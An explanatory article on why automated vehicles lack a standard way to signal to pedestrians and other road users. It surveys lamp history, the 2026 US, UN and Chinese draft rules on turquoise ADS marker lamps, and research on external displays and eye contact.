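# Why automated vehicles have no standard way to signal to other road users, and what a standard would have to settle

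## How road users signal to each other, and what changes without a driver

An automated vehicle can do the whole driving task itself for at least part of a trip, without a person watching the road. Pedestrians, cyclists and human drivers have to work out from the outside what it will do next, with no agreed set of signals to go by. Draft rules in the United States, China and the UN system cover only one message, that the vehicle is driving itself, which an optional turquoise lamp would show.

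Suppose a pedestrian wants to cross a street where there is no traffic light. A car with an empty driver's seat approaches and slows down. She can judge its speed and distance, but she cannot see its brake lamps, which face the traffic behind, and neither indicator is flashing. If there were a driver, she might look for a nod or a raised hand, although researchers disagree about how much people rely on eye contact. Without one, she cannot tell from the slowing alone whether the car is giving way to her, making room for a van further along, or about to pull in for a passenger a few metres past her.

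### Implicit and explicit signals

*Defining interactions* (Markkula, Madigan and colleagues, 2020) describes two road users as being in a "space-sharing conflict" when an observer can reasonably infer that both intend to occupy the same piece of road at the same time in the near future. The definition deliberately depends on the observer, because a driver may find the conflict obvious while a pedestrian looking at her phone is unaware of it. An interaction requires both road users to adapt their behaviour, so if the pedestrian waits and the driver carries on without adjusting anything, they have not interacted.

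Road users in such a conflict can do several things with a single action. They can move or help themselves to see, reveal where they mean to go or what they have noticed, ask others to move or look, or show thanks or annoyance. An implicit signal changes the road user's own movement or perception and can also be read by others as a signal or a request. An explicit signal can be read in the same way but does not change the road user's own movement or perception. Braking early for a pedestrian is implicit, while waving her across is explicit, as is any use of a lamp, a horn or a display. The distinction does not depend on whether the road user meant to communicate, because nobody on the street can observe that.

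A brake lamp is an explicit signal by this test, because the light itself does not slow the vehicle. But it comes on with the brake, so it is nearly as hard to fake as the slowing. An indicator is not tied to the vehicle's motion, so a driver can signal left and go straight on.

Road users communicate a great deal through movement. *Not all explicit cues help communicate* (2024) cites numerous studies in which a vehicle's distance, its speed and the time left before a collision influenced pedestrians' decisions to cross. Lee and Domeyer's *Editorial to the Special Issue on Road User Interactions* summarises a simulator study in which drivers drifted towards a pedestrian when they were yielding and away when they were not. The same editorial reports a verbal diary study of lane changes on German motorways, in which 42% of the communication relied on movement, 45% on context such as the spacing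 of vehicles, and only 13% on explicit signals such as indicators. These proportions may not hold at a crossing, because the study looked at drivers interacting with each other at speed. Research on encounters between drivers and pedestrians suggests that movement dominates early and explicit signals become more frequent as the two get closer.

Without a driver, there are no waves or nods. Tran, Dey and Tomitsch (2026), in *Rethinking External Communication of Autonomous Vehicles*, add that such social signals support familiarity, acceptance and trust. Markkula and colleagues point to the less obvious loss of an implicit signal. A driver who turns her head to see a pedestrian also shows the pedestrian, without any effort, that she is looking that way. An automated vehicle's sensors do not usually turn visibly towards what they detect, so an observer can still infer something from how the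 vehicle moves, but nothing from where it is looking.

### Which vehicles this concerns

SAE International's standard J3016 sorts driving automation into levels, and the only boundary that matters much for signalling is the one between Levels 2 and 3. At Level 2, which the standard calls partial driving automation, the car steers and brakes, but a human driver must keep watching the road and remains responsible, so other road users can still learn something from the driver's face and hands. From Level 3 upwards, an automated driving system, meaning the hardware and software that drives the car, does all the driving while it is switched on. At Level 3, a person must be ready to take over on request. At Level 4, the system doesn't need anyone to take over within the conditions it was designed for, and the vehicle may be empty.

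At Level 3, the person in the driver's seat may be answering email while the car drives itself. A pedestrian who catches her eye could take the glance as permission to cross, although it doesn't show what the car will do. Pedestrians are less likely to make this mistake when the seat is empty.

### The explicit signals vehicles already have

Automated driving systems can work the same lamps and horn as a human driver, but some legal definitions of the lamps refer to a driver. A United Nations treaty text on vehicle lighting defines the direction indicator as a lamp showing that "the driver intends to change direction". The Australian Government's *Australian Design Rule 67/00* (2006) uses nearly the same phrase, and defines the stop lamp by what "its driver is applying".

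The section *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders* of The Highway Code, the British rulebook for road users, sets out when to use most of these signals. Drivers also use them in other ways, several of which appear in the field observations that Markkula and colleagues collected.

| Signal | Official meaning | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Brake lamps | The brake is on; visible from behind | How hard the vehicle is braking, and whether it has stopped |
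| Indicators | The vehicle will turn, change lane or pull over on that side | Exactly where; the driver may also have forgotten to cancel |
| Reversing lamps | Reverse gear is engaged | Whether the vehicle is about to move |
| Hazard lamps | The vehicle is a temporary obstruction or, on fast roads, there is a hazard ahead | Drivers also use them to say thank you |
| Horn | A warning of the vehicle's presence | Drivers also use it to complain |
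| Headlamp flash | "I am here" | Nearly everything (see below) |

Brake lamps don't show whether a vehicle is slowing or has already stopped, and the difference matters. In *Enhanced Rear Lighting And Signaling Systems*, Lee, Wierwille and Klauer (2002) found that about 59% of the vehicles hit from behind in US crash records for 1997 to 1999 had already stopped in their lane. They suggested that stopped vehicles might need a separate signal, which would have to catch the attention of inattentive drivers because inattention was the most common cause of such crashes. In a British queue, a stopped vehicle's brake lamps may not be lit at all, because The Highway Code asks drivers to take their foot off the brake once the traffic behind has stopped, to reduce glare.

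The headlamp flash is the most ambiguous signal. Officially it means only "I am here", and The Highway Code tells drivers never to assume that it invites them to proceed. In practice, Markkula and colleagues list drivers flashing to let someone go first, to announce that they will go first themselves, and to make a slower car ahead move over. The first two meanings are opposites. In a petition to the UK Parliament, *flashing headlights should mean 'you have my permission to go'*, the petitioner complained of this ambiguity and suspected that it led to crashes, but admitted to having no statistics.

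A flash also does not show whom it is for. Safe Driving for Life's *Driving examiners give advice about flashing headlights* describes a near miss in which one driver flashes, another emerges from a side road, and a third, Emily, has to brake hard. The flash might have been an invitation to either Emily or the driver in the side road.

### External interfaces and signalling protocols

Engineers and designers have proposed new equipment to fill the gap. An external human-machine interface (eHMI) is any light, display, projection or sound that a vehicle uses to communicate with people outside it. *Taming the eHMI jungle* (Dey, Habibovic and colleagues, 2020) collected 70 eHMI concepts and classified them along 18 dimensions. The concepts ranged from text on the bodywork to laser projections on the road and messages to a pedestrian's wearable device. Many had never reached a working prototype.

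An interface is a piece of equipment, and a signalling protocol is an agreement about how to use it. The protocol has to settle the vocabulary (which messages exist), the form each message takes, the timing (when each message starts and ends) and the addressee (whom it is for). For an indicator, the vocabulary is "left" and "right", the form is a flashing lamp at that side of the vehicle, and the addressee is anyone who can see it. The timing also affects what the signal means. Under The Highway Code, a driver who wants to stop just after a side road should not signal until she is passing that road, because the same flash a second or two earlier would look like an intention to turn into it.

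Ford's researchers wanted a replacement for the driver's head nod and hand wave in self-driving vehicles, and according to Automotive Fleet they chose lights as the basis for "a visual communications protocol". A manufacturer can write such a protocol for its own fleet, but it becomes useful to pedestrians only when other manufacturers' cars follow it too.

A protocol has to define what a signal means, which a common lamp specification can leave open, though people often confuse the two. UNECE's *Regulation No 48*, the UN rule on installing vehicle lamps, covers direction indicators under headings such as presence, number, position, geometric visibility (the range of angles from which a person must be able to see the lamp), orientation and electrical connections. Two manufacturers could fit an identical new lamp that satisfies every heading of that kind, and one could light it when the vehicle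 is about to stop while the other lights it when the vehicle is about to set off. Regulators specify headlamps in great detail, but a headlamp flash still has at least three meanings because the specification covers only the beam and drivers improvised the meanings themselves.

Vehicles can also exchange data by radio with each other and with roadside equipment such as traffic lights, using technology called V2X ("vehicle-to-everything"). These exchanges need computing protocols, but engineers can define those completely without helping a pedestrian at the kerb, who cannot perceive a radio message. Dey and colleagues make the same distinction and leave the technical side of V2X out of their survey. If a car's transmission makes the pedestrian's phone buzz, however, the buzz is an external interface, and somebody has to decide what it means and when it should stop.

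### How lamps replaced the driver's arm

Road users lost a clear view of the driver once before, when cars acquired roofs and windows. Early motorists had signalled turns with an arm, but such gestures were now hard to see. Moore and Rumar (1999) give this as one reason why special vehicle signals appeared, in a passage from *Historical Development and Current Effectiveness of Rear Lighting Systems* quoted in Jalopnik's *How The Car Industry Said 'Let There Be Turn Signals'*. Some of the first devices imitated the driver's arm with luminous arms that unfolded from the side of the car. People have to learn what an abstract signal means, and once they know it well, engineers hesitate to change it.

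Turn signals were on sale before 1910, but only as accessories, according to The Henry Ford's *Left Turn Signal from a Ford Truck, 1938*, a museum record. Buick was the first American maker to fit them as standard, on its 1939 models, and they were a regular feature of American cars by the mid-1950s. Brake lamps also began as an addition to hand signals. The News Wheel's *The History of Brake Lights*, a popular account, reports that the first appeared as early as 1905 and that eleven US states required them by 1928.

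Written standards appeared alongside the signalling equipment or after it. Lee, Wierwille and Klauer date the first joint automobile lighting standard, by two American engineering societies, to 1918. By 1970 the federal government had a binding rule, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 108, which adopted the engineers' existing specifications for tail, brake, turn-signal, reversing and number-plate lamps. The rule came some sixty years after the first accessory indicators and mostly codified equipment that drivers already understood.

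The third brake lamp, mounted high at the centre, was adopted more deliberately. An experiment published in 1974 fitted San Francisco taxis with an amber rear lamp that flashed faster the harder the driver braked, and found roughly 60% fewer rear-end crashes. It was unclear whether the reduction came from the colour, the flashing, the brightness or simply the presence of another lamp. The researcher Rudolf Mortimer therefore tested three versions on more than 600 taxis, which covered almost 41 million miles. Taxis with a steady lamp had 4.4 rear-end crashes per million miles, those with a flashing lamp had 4.9, and those with a lamp whose flashing varied with deceleration had 5.2. The differences were not statistically significant, and there was no comparison group of ordinary taxis, but the results gave no support to the more complex signals. The US required a high central brake lamp on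 cars from model year 1986. Lee and colleagues report that its long-term effect levelled off at about 4% of rear-end crashes prevented. This figure is not directly comparable with the 60% from the 1974 experiment, which used a different lamp, but the gap is still a reason for caution about early results with any new signal.

A finished standard of this kind sets a lamp's colour, position and angles of visibility. For indicators it also sets the flash rate, which UN and US rules both keep between 60 and 120 flashes a minute. Makers can still choose the lamp's shape and light source. LEDs Magazine's *automotive industry embraces led use for forward lighting* dates North America's first all-LED rear cluster to the 2000 Cadillac DeVille, and drivers behind that car did not have to learn new signals.

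Even a mature standard can leave basic choices open. Urban Review STL's *Design* (2019) criticises the United States and Canada for allowing red rear indicators where other countries require amber. Mortimer recommended in 1970 that each function have its own lamp and colour, with red for braking, amber for turning and green-blue for the tail lamps. More than thirty years later, US rules still allowed manufacturers to combine the brake lamp and indicator in one red light. Changing a signal is also slow because old cars stay on the road. A 1967 study estimated that a complete changeover of rear lamps would take up to seven years, and Lee and colleagues thought it would take longer by 2002 because people were keeping their cars longer.

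The standard also restricts what anyone may add. In a 1976 *FMVSS Interpretation*, NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, said it would prohibit signs reading CAUTION and THANK YOU that flash in time with a truck's turn signals, because they could confuse other drivers and so weaken the turn signals. In another letter, NHTSA objected more broadly to messages and symbols "unfamiliar in the motoring environment" that could confuse, and any new signal is unfamiliar at first.

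## What automated vehicles signal today and what the rules say

Several companies have put unfamiliar signals on public roads all the same, some with special permission and some without. Each company chose its own.

### What is on the road

Waymo's Jaguar robotaxis have a display around the sensor dome on the roof. It shows a waiting passenger's initials so she can find her car, and it shows icons for other road users. A walking figure means the car is giving way to a pedestrian, which is useful to drivers behind who cannot see why it has stopped. Another icon warns cyclists that a passenger is about to get out.

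Zoox, which Amazon owns, carries passengers in a box-shaped vehicle without a steering wheel or pedals. It can drive in either direction, so the lamps at each end must be white when that end leads and red when it trails. Pedestrians cannot tell from the vehicle's shape which way it will set off, so the ordinary lamp colours matter more than on a normal car. Zoox also uses exterior lights and sounds to get the attention of people nearby.

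Mercedes-Benz has used turquoise lamps to show when Drive Pilot, its Level 3 system, is driving. The lamps tell police and nearby drivers that the person at the wheel may legitimately be watching a film. Mercedes needed permits for them in California, Nevada and Germany. Potter, in *Feds Wants Robotaxis To Use Cyan Lights To Signal Self-Driving Mode*, dates the American tests to 2023–2025 and traces the idea of such lamps to Mercedes. But the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith recalls in *Turquoise lamps on cars that cannot drive themselves* that Nevada officials were already debating an external signal in 2011. They nicknamed it the "Bresbulb" after Bruce Breslow, who ran the state's Department of Motor Vehicles.

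Baidu and Pony.ai run large robotaxi fleets in China with no documented display for other road users. At least one Chinese developer does use coloured lamps. Smith shows a photograph of a robotaxi with a blue light at each top corner of the rear window, but does not know whether the lights stay on when a person is driving. If they do, other road users can use them to identify the fleet but not to tell who is in control.

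Most cars in China with blue driver-assistance lights cannot drive themselves. In 2022 carmakers began fitting these "little blue lights", which come on when a driver-assistance system is steering and braking. *“小蓝灯”乱象被规范 智驾ADS标志灯迎来新国标* (2026), from the business news outlet Jiemian (界面新闻), describes lights on mirror housings, in tail-lamp clusters and on roofs, with no common rule for brightness, form or when they come on. Gasgoo's *External Driver-Assistance Indicator Lights Banned for Failing to Meet China's National Standards* (2026) classes the vast majority of cars with these lights as "Level 2+", an industry label for the more advanced Level 2 systems.

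Smith also saw Level 2 cars with turquoise lights, from more than one manufacturer, in the showrooms of a Chinese shopping mall. He doubts that the public associates the colour with automation yet, and worries that it never will if the lamp also appears on cars that need an attentive driver. A police officer who sees someone asleep in a car with its turquoise lamp on has to know whether that person should be awake, and an answer of "maybe no but also maybe yes" doesn't help her.

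### The exemptions for Zoox and Aurora

In the United States, regulators can exempt a company from a rule that its vehicle cannot meet. In July 2026 NHTSA granted Zoox an exemption for its robotaxi, whose design conflicts with federal standards written for vehicles with a driver and manual controls. NHTSA wants to rewrite the standards, including those for vehicle lighting, so that such exemptions are no longer needed. An exemption makes a vehicle lawful but does not give its lights an agreed meaning, so Zoox's exemption did not make its signals a model for other manufacturers.

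When a truck stops on a highway, federal rules normally require its driver to set out three reflective triangles or at least six burning flares (fusees). A driverless truck has nobody to do this, so Aurora, which runs such trucks, asked the trucking regulator, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, to let it use flashing amber beacons on the cab instead. According to PolicyRisk's *Trucks Get Green Light for Flashing Amber Brake Lights*, the agency granted the exemption for five years from 7 October 2026.

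Aurora's evidence for its warning beacons was thin. PolicyRisk's *Self-Driving Trucks Get Flashing Light Pass from Feds?* summarises a trial from October 2025 to January 2026 in which 34 trucks covered more than 500,000 miles, but the beacons were on for less than ten hours in total. Aurora reported no crashes during those hours. Even if a crash happened on average every three hours and twenty minutes of beacon time, about one trial in twenty of this length would still have none. The better argument for the beacons is that nobody has to walk along the edge of a highway to put out warning triangles.

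The beacons are also easier to accept than most new signals because drivers already associate flashing amber with a hazard ahead. They give the same warning as the device they replace. Aurora asked for the exemption to cover any other carrier running Level 4 trucks that first notifies the agency in writing, so its solution could become common practice without a new lighting standard.

### Which documents bind a manufacturer

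Much of what people call standards in this field is advice. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has published two documents on visual communication from automated vehicles to other road users, and no law requires companies to follow either. ISO/TR 23049:2018 is a technical report, which provides information and sets no requirements. ISO/PAS 23735:2025 is a publicly available specification, which ISO uses for guidance that has not gone through the full process of becoming an international standard.

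The turquoise lamp, called an automated driving system (ADS) marker lamp, is an exterior lamp that is lit only while the ADS is driving. The most detailed guidance on it is SAE International's J3134, first issued in May 2019. The current version, *Automated Driving System (ADS) Marker Lamp* (2025), is a "recommended practice" that covers how the lamp should perform, where it goes and when it switches on and off. J3134 is voluntary too, although regulators can copy its values into law.

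The UN's Global Forum for Road Traffic Safety goes slightly further on what vehicles should communicate. In a passage Smith quotes, it recommends that Level 4 and 5 systems communicate with other road users "in a clear, effective and consistent way" about their status and intention, but it doesn't specify a signal. Singapore asks for prominent markings on autonomous vehicles in public road trials. These markings identify the vehicle but don't show whether the system or a safety driver is in control.

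Binding law mostly restricts what a manufacturer can add, and it works differently in each of the main jurisdictions.

In the United States, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 108 (FMVSS 108) sets the colours of the lamps every vehicle must have. SEMA News' *NHTSA to Correct Lighting Standard References to Blue and Green Colors* explains that headlamps, tail lamps and side markers may not be blue or green, though a manufacturer may tint the lens if the emitted light is still white, amber or red. Smith points out that the standard forbids an additional lamp only if it impairs the effectiveness of the required ones. The standard therefore does not specifically ban a turquoise marker lamp, and the manufacturer has to judge whether the lamp impairs the required ones.

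NHTSA has narrowed that judgement through its interpretation letters. It reads the standard as requiring extra lamps to be steady-burning, with one exception, and to be placed where nobody could confuse them with the required lamps. States also have their own rules for vehicles on their roads, and Mercedes got its American permissions from California and Nevada.

UN Regulation 48, which many countries in Europe and elsewhere apply, lists the lamps that a vehicle must or may have and the colour of each. The list does not include a turquoise marker lamp. An authority must also approve a new type of vehicle before the maker can sell it, whereas American manufacturers certify their own. A European maker must therefore ask permission before trying a turquoise lamp, as Mercedes did in Germany.

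China's mandatory standard GB 4785-2019 restricts the colours of exterior lamps on civilian vehicles. 界面新闻 lists four permitted colours, white, red, yellow and amber, while Gasgoo counts yellow and amber as one. Blue is not allowed because China reserves it for police cars, fire engines and other special vehicles. The little blue lights spread for four years despite this rule.

### How China banned the blue lights and then drafted a rule

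Chinese regulators considered marker lamps before most of the blue lights appeared. According to Gasgoo, a 2021 draft on light-signalling devices set requirements for the colour and light distribution of ADS marker lamps in an appendix, and reserved the lamps for cars and trucks at Level 3 and above. The final standard, GB 5920-2024, omitted those clauses. By then, carmakers had adopted the lamps without limiting them to vehicles that drive themselves.

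In the summer of 2026, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) reportedly moved to bar blue driver-assistance (ADAS) lights from new car models. Carmakers apply to the ministry in batches to have new models listed. TechNode's *China reportedly moves to bar blue ADAS lights on newly certified vehicle* (2026) reported that, from the 410th batch, which opened on 27 July, testing agencies would reject any model with the lights. Cars already on the road were not affected, and the authorities were still studying what to do about them.

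The news caused an argument online, and on 29 July the China Automotive Standardization Research Institute published an explanation. It said that the lights were not among the signalling devices the current standard permits, that they could dazzle other drivers at night, and that people were taking advantage of cars displaying them by cutting in or following closely. The first objection follows directly from the standard, but the other two need measurements and observations on the road to support them.

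Geely told Gasgoo that it would comply. A lighting supplier expected little disruption, because the lights were cheap and manufacturers only had to leave them out of new designs. LED makers could lose more, since some had developed special blue components and adapted their production lines, but most had invested fairly little.

On 20 October, twelve weeks after the refusals began, MIIT published a draft revision of GB 4785 that would make marker lamps legal for the first time. According to 新华网's *国标拟新增自动驾驶系统标志灯要求 L2及以下禁用* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, the draft defines a marker lamp as one that shows other road users that the vehicle's automated driving system is active. Vehicles at Level 3 and above could have a blue-green lamp, but those at Level 2 and below could not have one in any colour. The ministry kept the substance of the July ban and added a lawful use for the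 vehicles that the 2021 draft was meant for.

The draft also blocks some obvious ways around the ban. While a car is on a public road with its automated system off, it may not light any lamp that the standard does not define, according to *智驾“小蓝灯”迎来国标，拟启用“蓝绿色”标志灯* (2026) in the newspaper National Business Daily (每日经济新闻). In the same report, Wang Yu of the China Association of Productivity Promotion Centers says he thinks the lamp should show who is responsible for the driving, not advertise a feature. *重磅！智驾“小蓝灯”迎来新规，L3及以上车型才能安装智驾标志灯* (2026), a summary of the draft on the technology blog 互联网的一些事, adds that even parked cars and cars off public roads may not show colours close to blue-green.

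MIIT proposes that the standard take effect on 1 January 2028. New models would have to meet the marker-lamp rules from that day, and already approved models would have to meet them from the 37th month, January 2031. The transition of up to 48 months mentioned in some reports applies to other parts of the standard, such as headlamp levelling.

Under this timetable, a new Level 3 model will have no lawful marker lamp until 2028 unless MIIT makes an exception, because the present colour limits apply to both Level 2 and Level 3 cars. This is the case although the first Level 3 cars are already operating in selected areas and China's new safety standard for automated driving systems is due to take effect in July 2027.

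An engineer quoted in *工信部征求意见稿规定L3及以上车型方可使用小蓝灯* (2026), from Sina's technology desk (新浪科技), explains that carmakers can recolour multicolour lamps on older cars through software but would have to replace single-colour ones. The draft forbids the lamp on Level 2 cars, so the only useful software update for them would switch it off.

### The three drafts of 2026

NHTSA announced its proposal on 23 October, three days after China's. It appeared in the Federal Register on 26 October as document 2026-21794. PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Tweaks Rules So Robo-Cars Can Skip Driver-Side Labels* gives its title as "Modernization of FMVSS No. 108 To Accommodate ADS-Equipped Vehicles". EconoTimes' *U.S. Draft Would Allow Cyan Lamps When Occupants Aren’t Expected to Monitor* (2026) and Potter describe the proposal's lamp rules in similar terms. The latest text at the UN is *ADS marker lamps* (2026), a working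 draft of 7 September from GTB, an international group of vehicle-lighting experts. The intensity and height figures below come from technical specifications that GTB circulated on 1 June. Intensity is given in candelas (cd), which measure how strong a light is in a given direction.

| | United States (NHTSA) | UN system (GTB) | China (MIIT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | Cyan | Blue-green | Blue-green |
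| Number and position | One or two at the front, at the rear and on each side, so four to eight in all; at least 15 inches (38 cm) above the ground | Front, rear and side lamps; at least 25 cm above the ground in the June text; a roof-mounted option is under discussion | A pair at the front and a pair at the rear; side lamps depend on vehicle length |
| Intensity | Lamp specifications draw on SAE J3134 | Front 50–300 cd by day and 10–125 cd at night; rear 20–120 cd by day and 4–42 cd at night (June text) | No figures reported |
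| Activation | On while the ADS drives and no occupant is expected to watch the road | Automatic while the ADS does the driving | Automatic at Level 3 and above; no manual switch |
| Is fitting required? | No | No; countries might also be able to prohibit the lamps | No; forbidden on vehicles below Level 3 |
| Stage in early December 2026 | Comments closed on 25 November | Working draft with open questions | Comments open until 19 December |

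None of these texts is in force. They all call for roughly the same colour, tie the lamps to the state of the system, and let the manufacturer decide whether to fit them. The UN draft's June specifications required front and rear lamps, but its September text covers lamps only "if fitted".

If every maker followed the American draft, a lit cyan lamp would mean that the system was driving. Because the lamps are optional, the absence of a cyan light could mean a human driver, an automated system whose maker had not fitted lamps, or a broken lamp. NHTSA says it has too little information to require the lamps on all automated vehicles. It has not estimated their safety benefits, and it expects no regulatory costs from an optional lamp. Garner-Bunch (2026), in *Blue-green lights could signal driverless operation under NHTSA proposal*, notes that trucks could also use the lamps.

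The American and Chinese drafts have similar rules for when the lamps turn on, but they differ in some common situations. Under NHTSA's draft, a robotaxi being tested with a safety driver would have to keep its lamps off even while the automated system steers and brakes, because an occupant is expected to monitor the driving. China's draft bases the rule on the level of the active function, so a Level 3 car must keep its lamps off while the driver uses a Level 2 function. O'Neill (2026), in *The NHTSA Wants Custom Lights To Identify Driverless Cars*, describes the American lamps as on whenever the vehicle is in operation, which would make them a label for the vehicle rather than a sign that automation is active. This conflicts with the more detailed accounts by Potter and EconoTimes.

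The rules conflict more sharply over what happens when the vehicle turns. Potter reports that NHTSA would keep each marker lamp visually separate from other lights and have all the marker lamps switch on and off together. China would allow a marker lamp to share a housing with a direction indicator, among other lamps, if the electronics switch properly between the two functions. A submission to the UN group in September, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS marker lamps* (2026), would let the marker lamp go out on the side where the indicator is flashing. A car that did this would break the American rule whenever it signalled a turn, because one of its marker lamps would be off while the others were on.

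Judging by the reported dimensions, a manufacturer could probably still design one lamp arrangement for all three markets. An ordinary car with six separate lamps, two at the front, two at the rear and one on each side, all at least 38 cm above the ground, would fit the limits on number and height. Long vehicles are harder because China would require at least one more lamp on each side for vehicles of six metres or more, bringing the total to the American maximum of eight. Manufacturers would also need the three regulators to agree on which shades count as blue-green and how bright the lamps may be. The UN group has not yet settled how to define day and night for its two levels of intensity.

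The American and Chinese drafts would also change lighting rules that assume someone is there to work the controls. NHTSA would limit certain requirements for indicator, hazard-lamp and headlamp controls to vehicles with manually operated driving controls. China would let the automated system operate the lamps itself. In the short run, these changes may matter more to other road users than a turquoise lamp, because people already know what the existing lamps mean.

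### What no standard covers

A vehicle could send four kinds of message to people outside it: status ("I am driving myself"), intention ("I am stopping"), perception ("I have seen you") and instruction ("you may cross"). The three drafts cover only status. The September submission to the UN group supports the lamps because of public acceptance, traffic management and enforcement, and easier passage for emergency vehicles. None of these helps a pedestrian who sees an empty car slowing down, because she can probably guess that it is driving itself and a turquoise lamp would only confirm this.

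An automated vehicle can signal its intentions with the same brake lamps and indicators as any other car. No standard provides a signal for "I am giving way", "I will stay stopped" or "I am about to set off", even though the UN road-safety forum recommends communicating intention. There is also no standard signal to show what the vehicle has perceived. A pedestrian who sees Waymo's walking figure can perhaps infer that the car has detected someone, but Waymo defined the icon and its competitors don't have to use it. Nor is there a standard signal for giving instructions to other road users, and no text settles whether a vehicle should give them.

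Some rules make these gaps harder to fill by experiment. A lamp that pulsed before the vehicle moved off would conflict with NHTSA's preference for steady extra lamps. China's draft bans text on lamps other than illuminated logos and lit patterns that form expressive human or animal faces, according to *汽车自动驾驶系统标志灯将有统一标尺* (2026), a report in the Shanghai Securities News (上海证券报). The draft would therefore prohibit a smiling front end or the words "after you", although no one has yet agreed on a better way to convey the same message.

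No rule in force and none of the three drafts specifies a sound for an automated vehicle to signal "I have seen you" or "I am about to move". Vehicles must have horns, and many countries require quiet electric vehicles to make a noise at low speed, but those sounds signal that a vehicle is present, whether or not a person is driving.

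## Whether automated vehicles need a new signal

Engineers have designed dozens of displays to fill these gaps, but researchers still dispute whether other road users need any of them. *External human–machine interfaces* (de Winter and Dodou, 2022) reviews the dispute. De Winter and Dodou wrote it after fellow researchers told them informally that the displays seemed more of a gimmick than something future traffic would use. Tran and colleagues reviewed 620 publications and found the question still open. They considered pooling the results statistically, but the experiments' measures differed too much for that to make sense.

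The usual case for a new signal runs as follows:

1. Pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers rely on explicit signals from drivers, such as eye contact and gestures.
2. Automation removes those signals.
3. The vehicle's movement and its existing lamps do not make up for the loss.
4. An added display would make up for it.
5. The display would do more good than harm.

People rely on drivers' signals much less than the argument for a new signal assumes, except when a car is close and either moving slowly or stopped. That argument therefore applies mostly to those encounters.

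### How much people rely on the driver

Gestures are rare on ordinary urban streets. In late 2017, observers recorded 701 encounters between pedestrians and vehicles at six sites in Leeds, Munich and Athens where the speed limit was about 50 km/h. Fewer than 1% of the drivers sounded the horn or flashed their headlights, and about 4% made a hand gesture. About 6% of the pedestrians gestured.

The observers had also meant to record eye contact, but gave up after a pilot study because they could not reliably tell when it had happened. Most pedestrians (89%) looked towards the approaching vehicle. Of those who answered a questionnaire afterwards, 27% said they had used eye contact to show that they intended to cross.

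People may also overestimate how much of a driver they can see. In *Eye Contact Between Pedestrians and Drivers*, AlAdawy, Glazer and colleagues (2019) showed photographs of an approaching car to people recruited online, 180 in each of two experiments. The photographs covered nine lighting conditions, including glare and night, and six distances from 5 to 30 metres. One group said whether the car had a driver, and the other said where the driver was looking. At 15 metres, 91% of the answers about the driver's gaze were "I can't see", and even at 5 metres about 60% were. When participants did judge the driver's gaze, they were right 60% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. The share of participants who believed that pedestrians could make eye contact through a windscreen fell from 79% before the experiments to 53% afterwards.

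AlAdawy and colleagues conclude that in most situations pedestrians decide from the vehicle's movement alone. They point out that a car travelling at 20 mph (32 km/h) covers 30 metres in 3.3 seconds, less time than pedestrians want for crossing, so anyone who crosses in front of it must have decided before she could see the driver. But the calculation assumes the car keeps its speed. A car that slows for a pedestrian gives her more time, and it may be only a few metres away when she steps off the kerb.

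Eye-tracking studies suggest that people do look for the driver at that point. *Gaze patterns in pedestrian interaction with vehicles* (Dey, Walker and colleagues, 2019) tracked the gaze of 26 people as a car approached and slowed down for them. They looked at the surroundings or the road ahead of the car while it was far away, then at the windscreen as it came closer. De Winter and Dodou describe two studies in car parks that fit this pattern. In one, 36 people wearing eye trackers often glanced at drivers, but also at the wheels and backs of cars. In the other, pedestrians looked at the driver in 65% of encounters. The driver tended either to stop or to carry on when the pedestrian looked at them, and was more likely to slow down without stopping when the pedestrian did not, which the researchers read as hesitation.

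Pedestrians may glance at the windscreen without the driver's face affecting their decision to cross. *The effect of drivers' eye contact on pedestrians' perceived safety* (Onkhar et al., 2022) tested whether eye contact affects that decision, using videos that varied its timing and whether the car gave way. Participants held down a key whenever they thought it was safe to cross. Eye contact made them much more willing to cross when the car was slowing down or waiting. It had no effect while the car was far away, and it did not persuade them to cross in front of a car that was driving off.

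Pedestrians also use eye contact to influence drivers. The Association for Psychological Science's *Safe Crossings* describes a field experiment in which more drivers stopped at a crossing when the pedestrian looked them in the eye. Automation removes this influence, but a display does not have to replace it, because an automated vehicle should give way to pedestrians whether or not they look at it.

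### What people do when the driver disappears

The most direct way to find out what people miss when they can't see a driver is a Wizard-of-Oz study, a field experiment in which a hidden human drives a car that appears to drive itself. For *Ghost Driver* (2016), Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues hid their driver in a car seat costume. They put a roof sensor and stickers reading "Stanford Autonomous Car" on a Volkswagen, then drove it over a crosswalk at a car park exit and around a traffic circle on the Stanford campus.

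Cameras filmed 67 people who encountered the car. Of the 30 who gave interviews, 24 had noticed that there was no driver and 26 thought the car was driving itself. Only two of the 67 clearly tried to avoid passing in front of it. Both did so on the second day, when the hidden driver approached faster, stopped later and briefly moved forward again after a full stop, just as the pedestrian was about to cross. Both looked for a driver who could clear up the confusion.

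*The Case for Implicit External Human-Machine Interfaces for Autonomous Vehicles* (Moore et al., 2019) describes a test of a similar car in everyday traffic, again without a display. Every pedestrian crossed in front of it, and some did not notice anything unusual. A companion paper, *Visualizing implicit eHMI for autonomous vehicles* (2019), adds that they hesitated little, although the car's only signal was to stop at the crosswalk. The researchers concluded that movement may be enough in routine encounters. This seems right, but few movements are easier to interpret than a car stopping at a crosswalk.

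Other results are less reassuring. *On-Road and Online Studies to Investigate Beliefs and Behaviors* (2020) describes a hidden-driver experiment with 130 people in the Netherlands, which confirmed that pedestrians change their behaviour when they meet a car that appears to have no driver. AlAdawy and colleagues cite an experiment with a dummy steering wheel in which many pedestrians said they would not cross in front of a driverless vehicle, because nobody could confirm having seen them. The pedestrians at Stanford may have felt the same unease, and some told interviewers so, but they had somewhere to go and nearly all of them crossed.

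### When a display adds something to movement

A display can help only if it tells people something they cannot already see from the car's movement. De Winter and Dodou illustrate this with a virtual-reality experiment by De Clercq and colleagues, in which participants held down a button whenever they felt safe to cross. In trials where the car stopped, it always began to brake 35 metres away, and a display on its front switched to its "giving way" state at 50, 35 or 20 metres. Once the display had switched, more participants felt safe than in trials without a display. The gain was largest when the display switched at 50 metres, before the car had started to slow.

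De Winter and Dodou call it "superhuman performance" when a vehicle announces that it is about to slow down, because human drivers have no good way to do this. This is their best argument, since it would hold even if pedestrians never looked at drivers. But to signal before it brakes, the vehicle must already have detected the pedestrian and committed to stopping, so it could simply brake sooner. Its passengers would lose a little time, but everyone nearby could see it slowing, including people who had never learned what the display meant.

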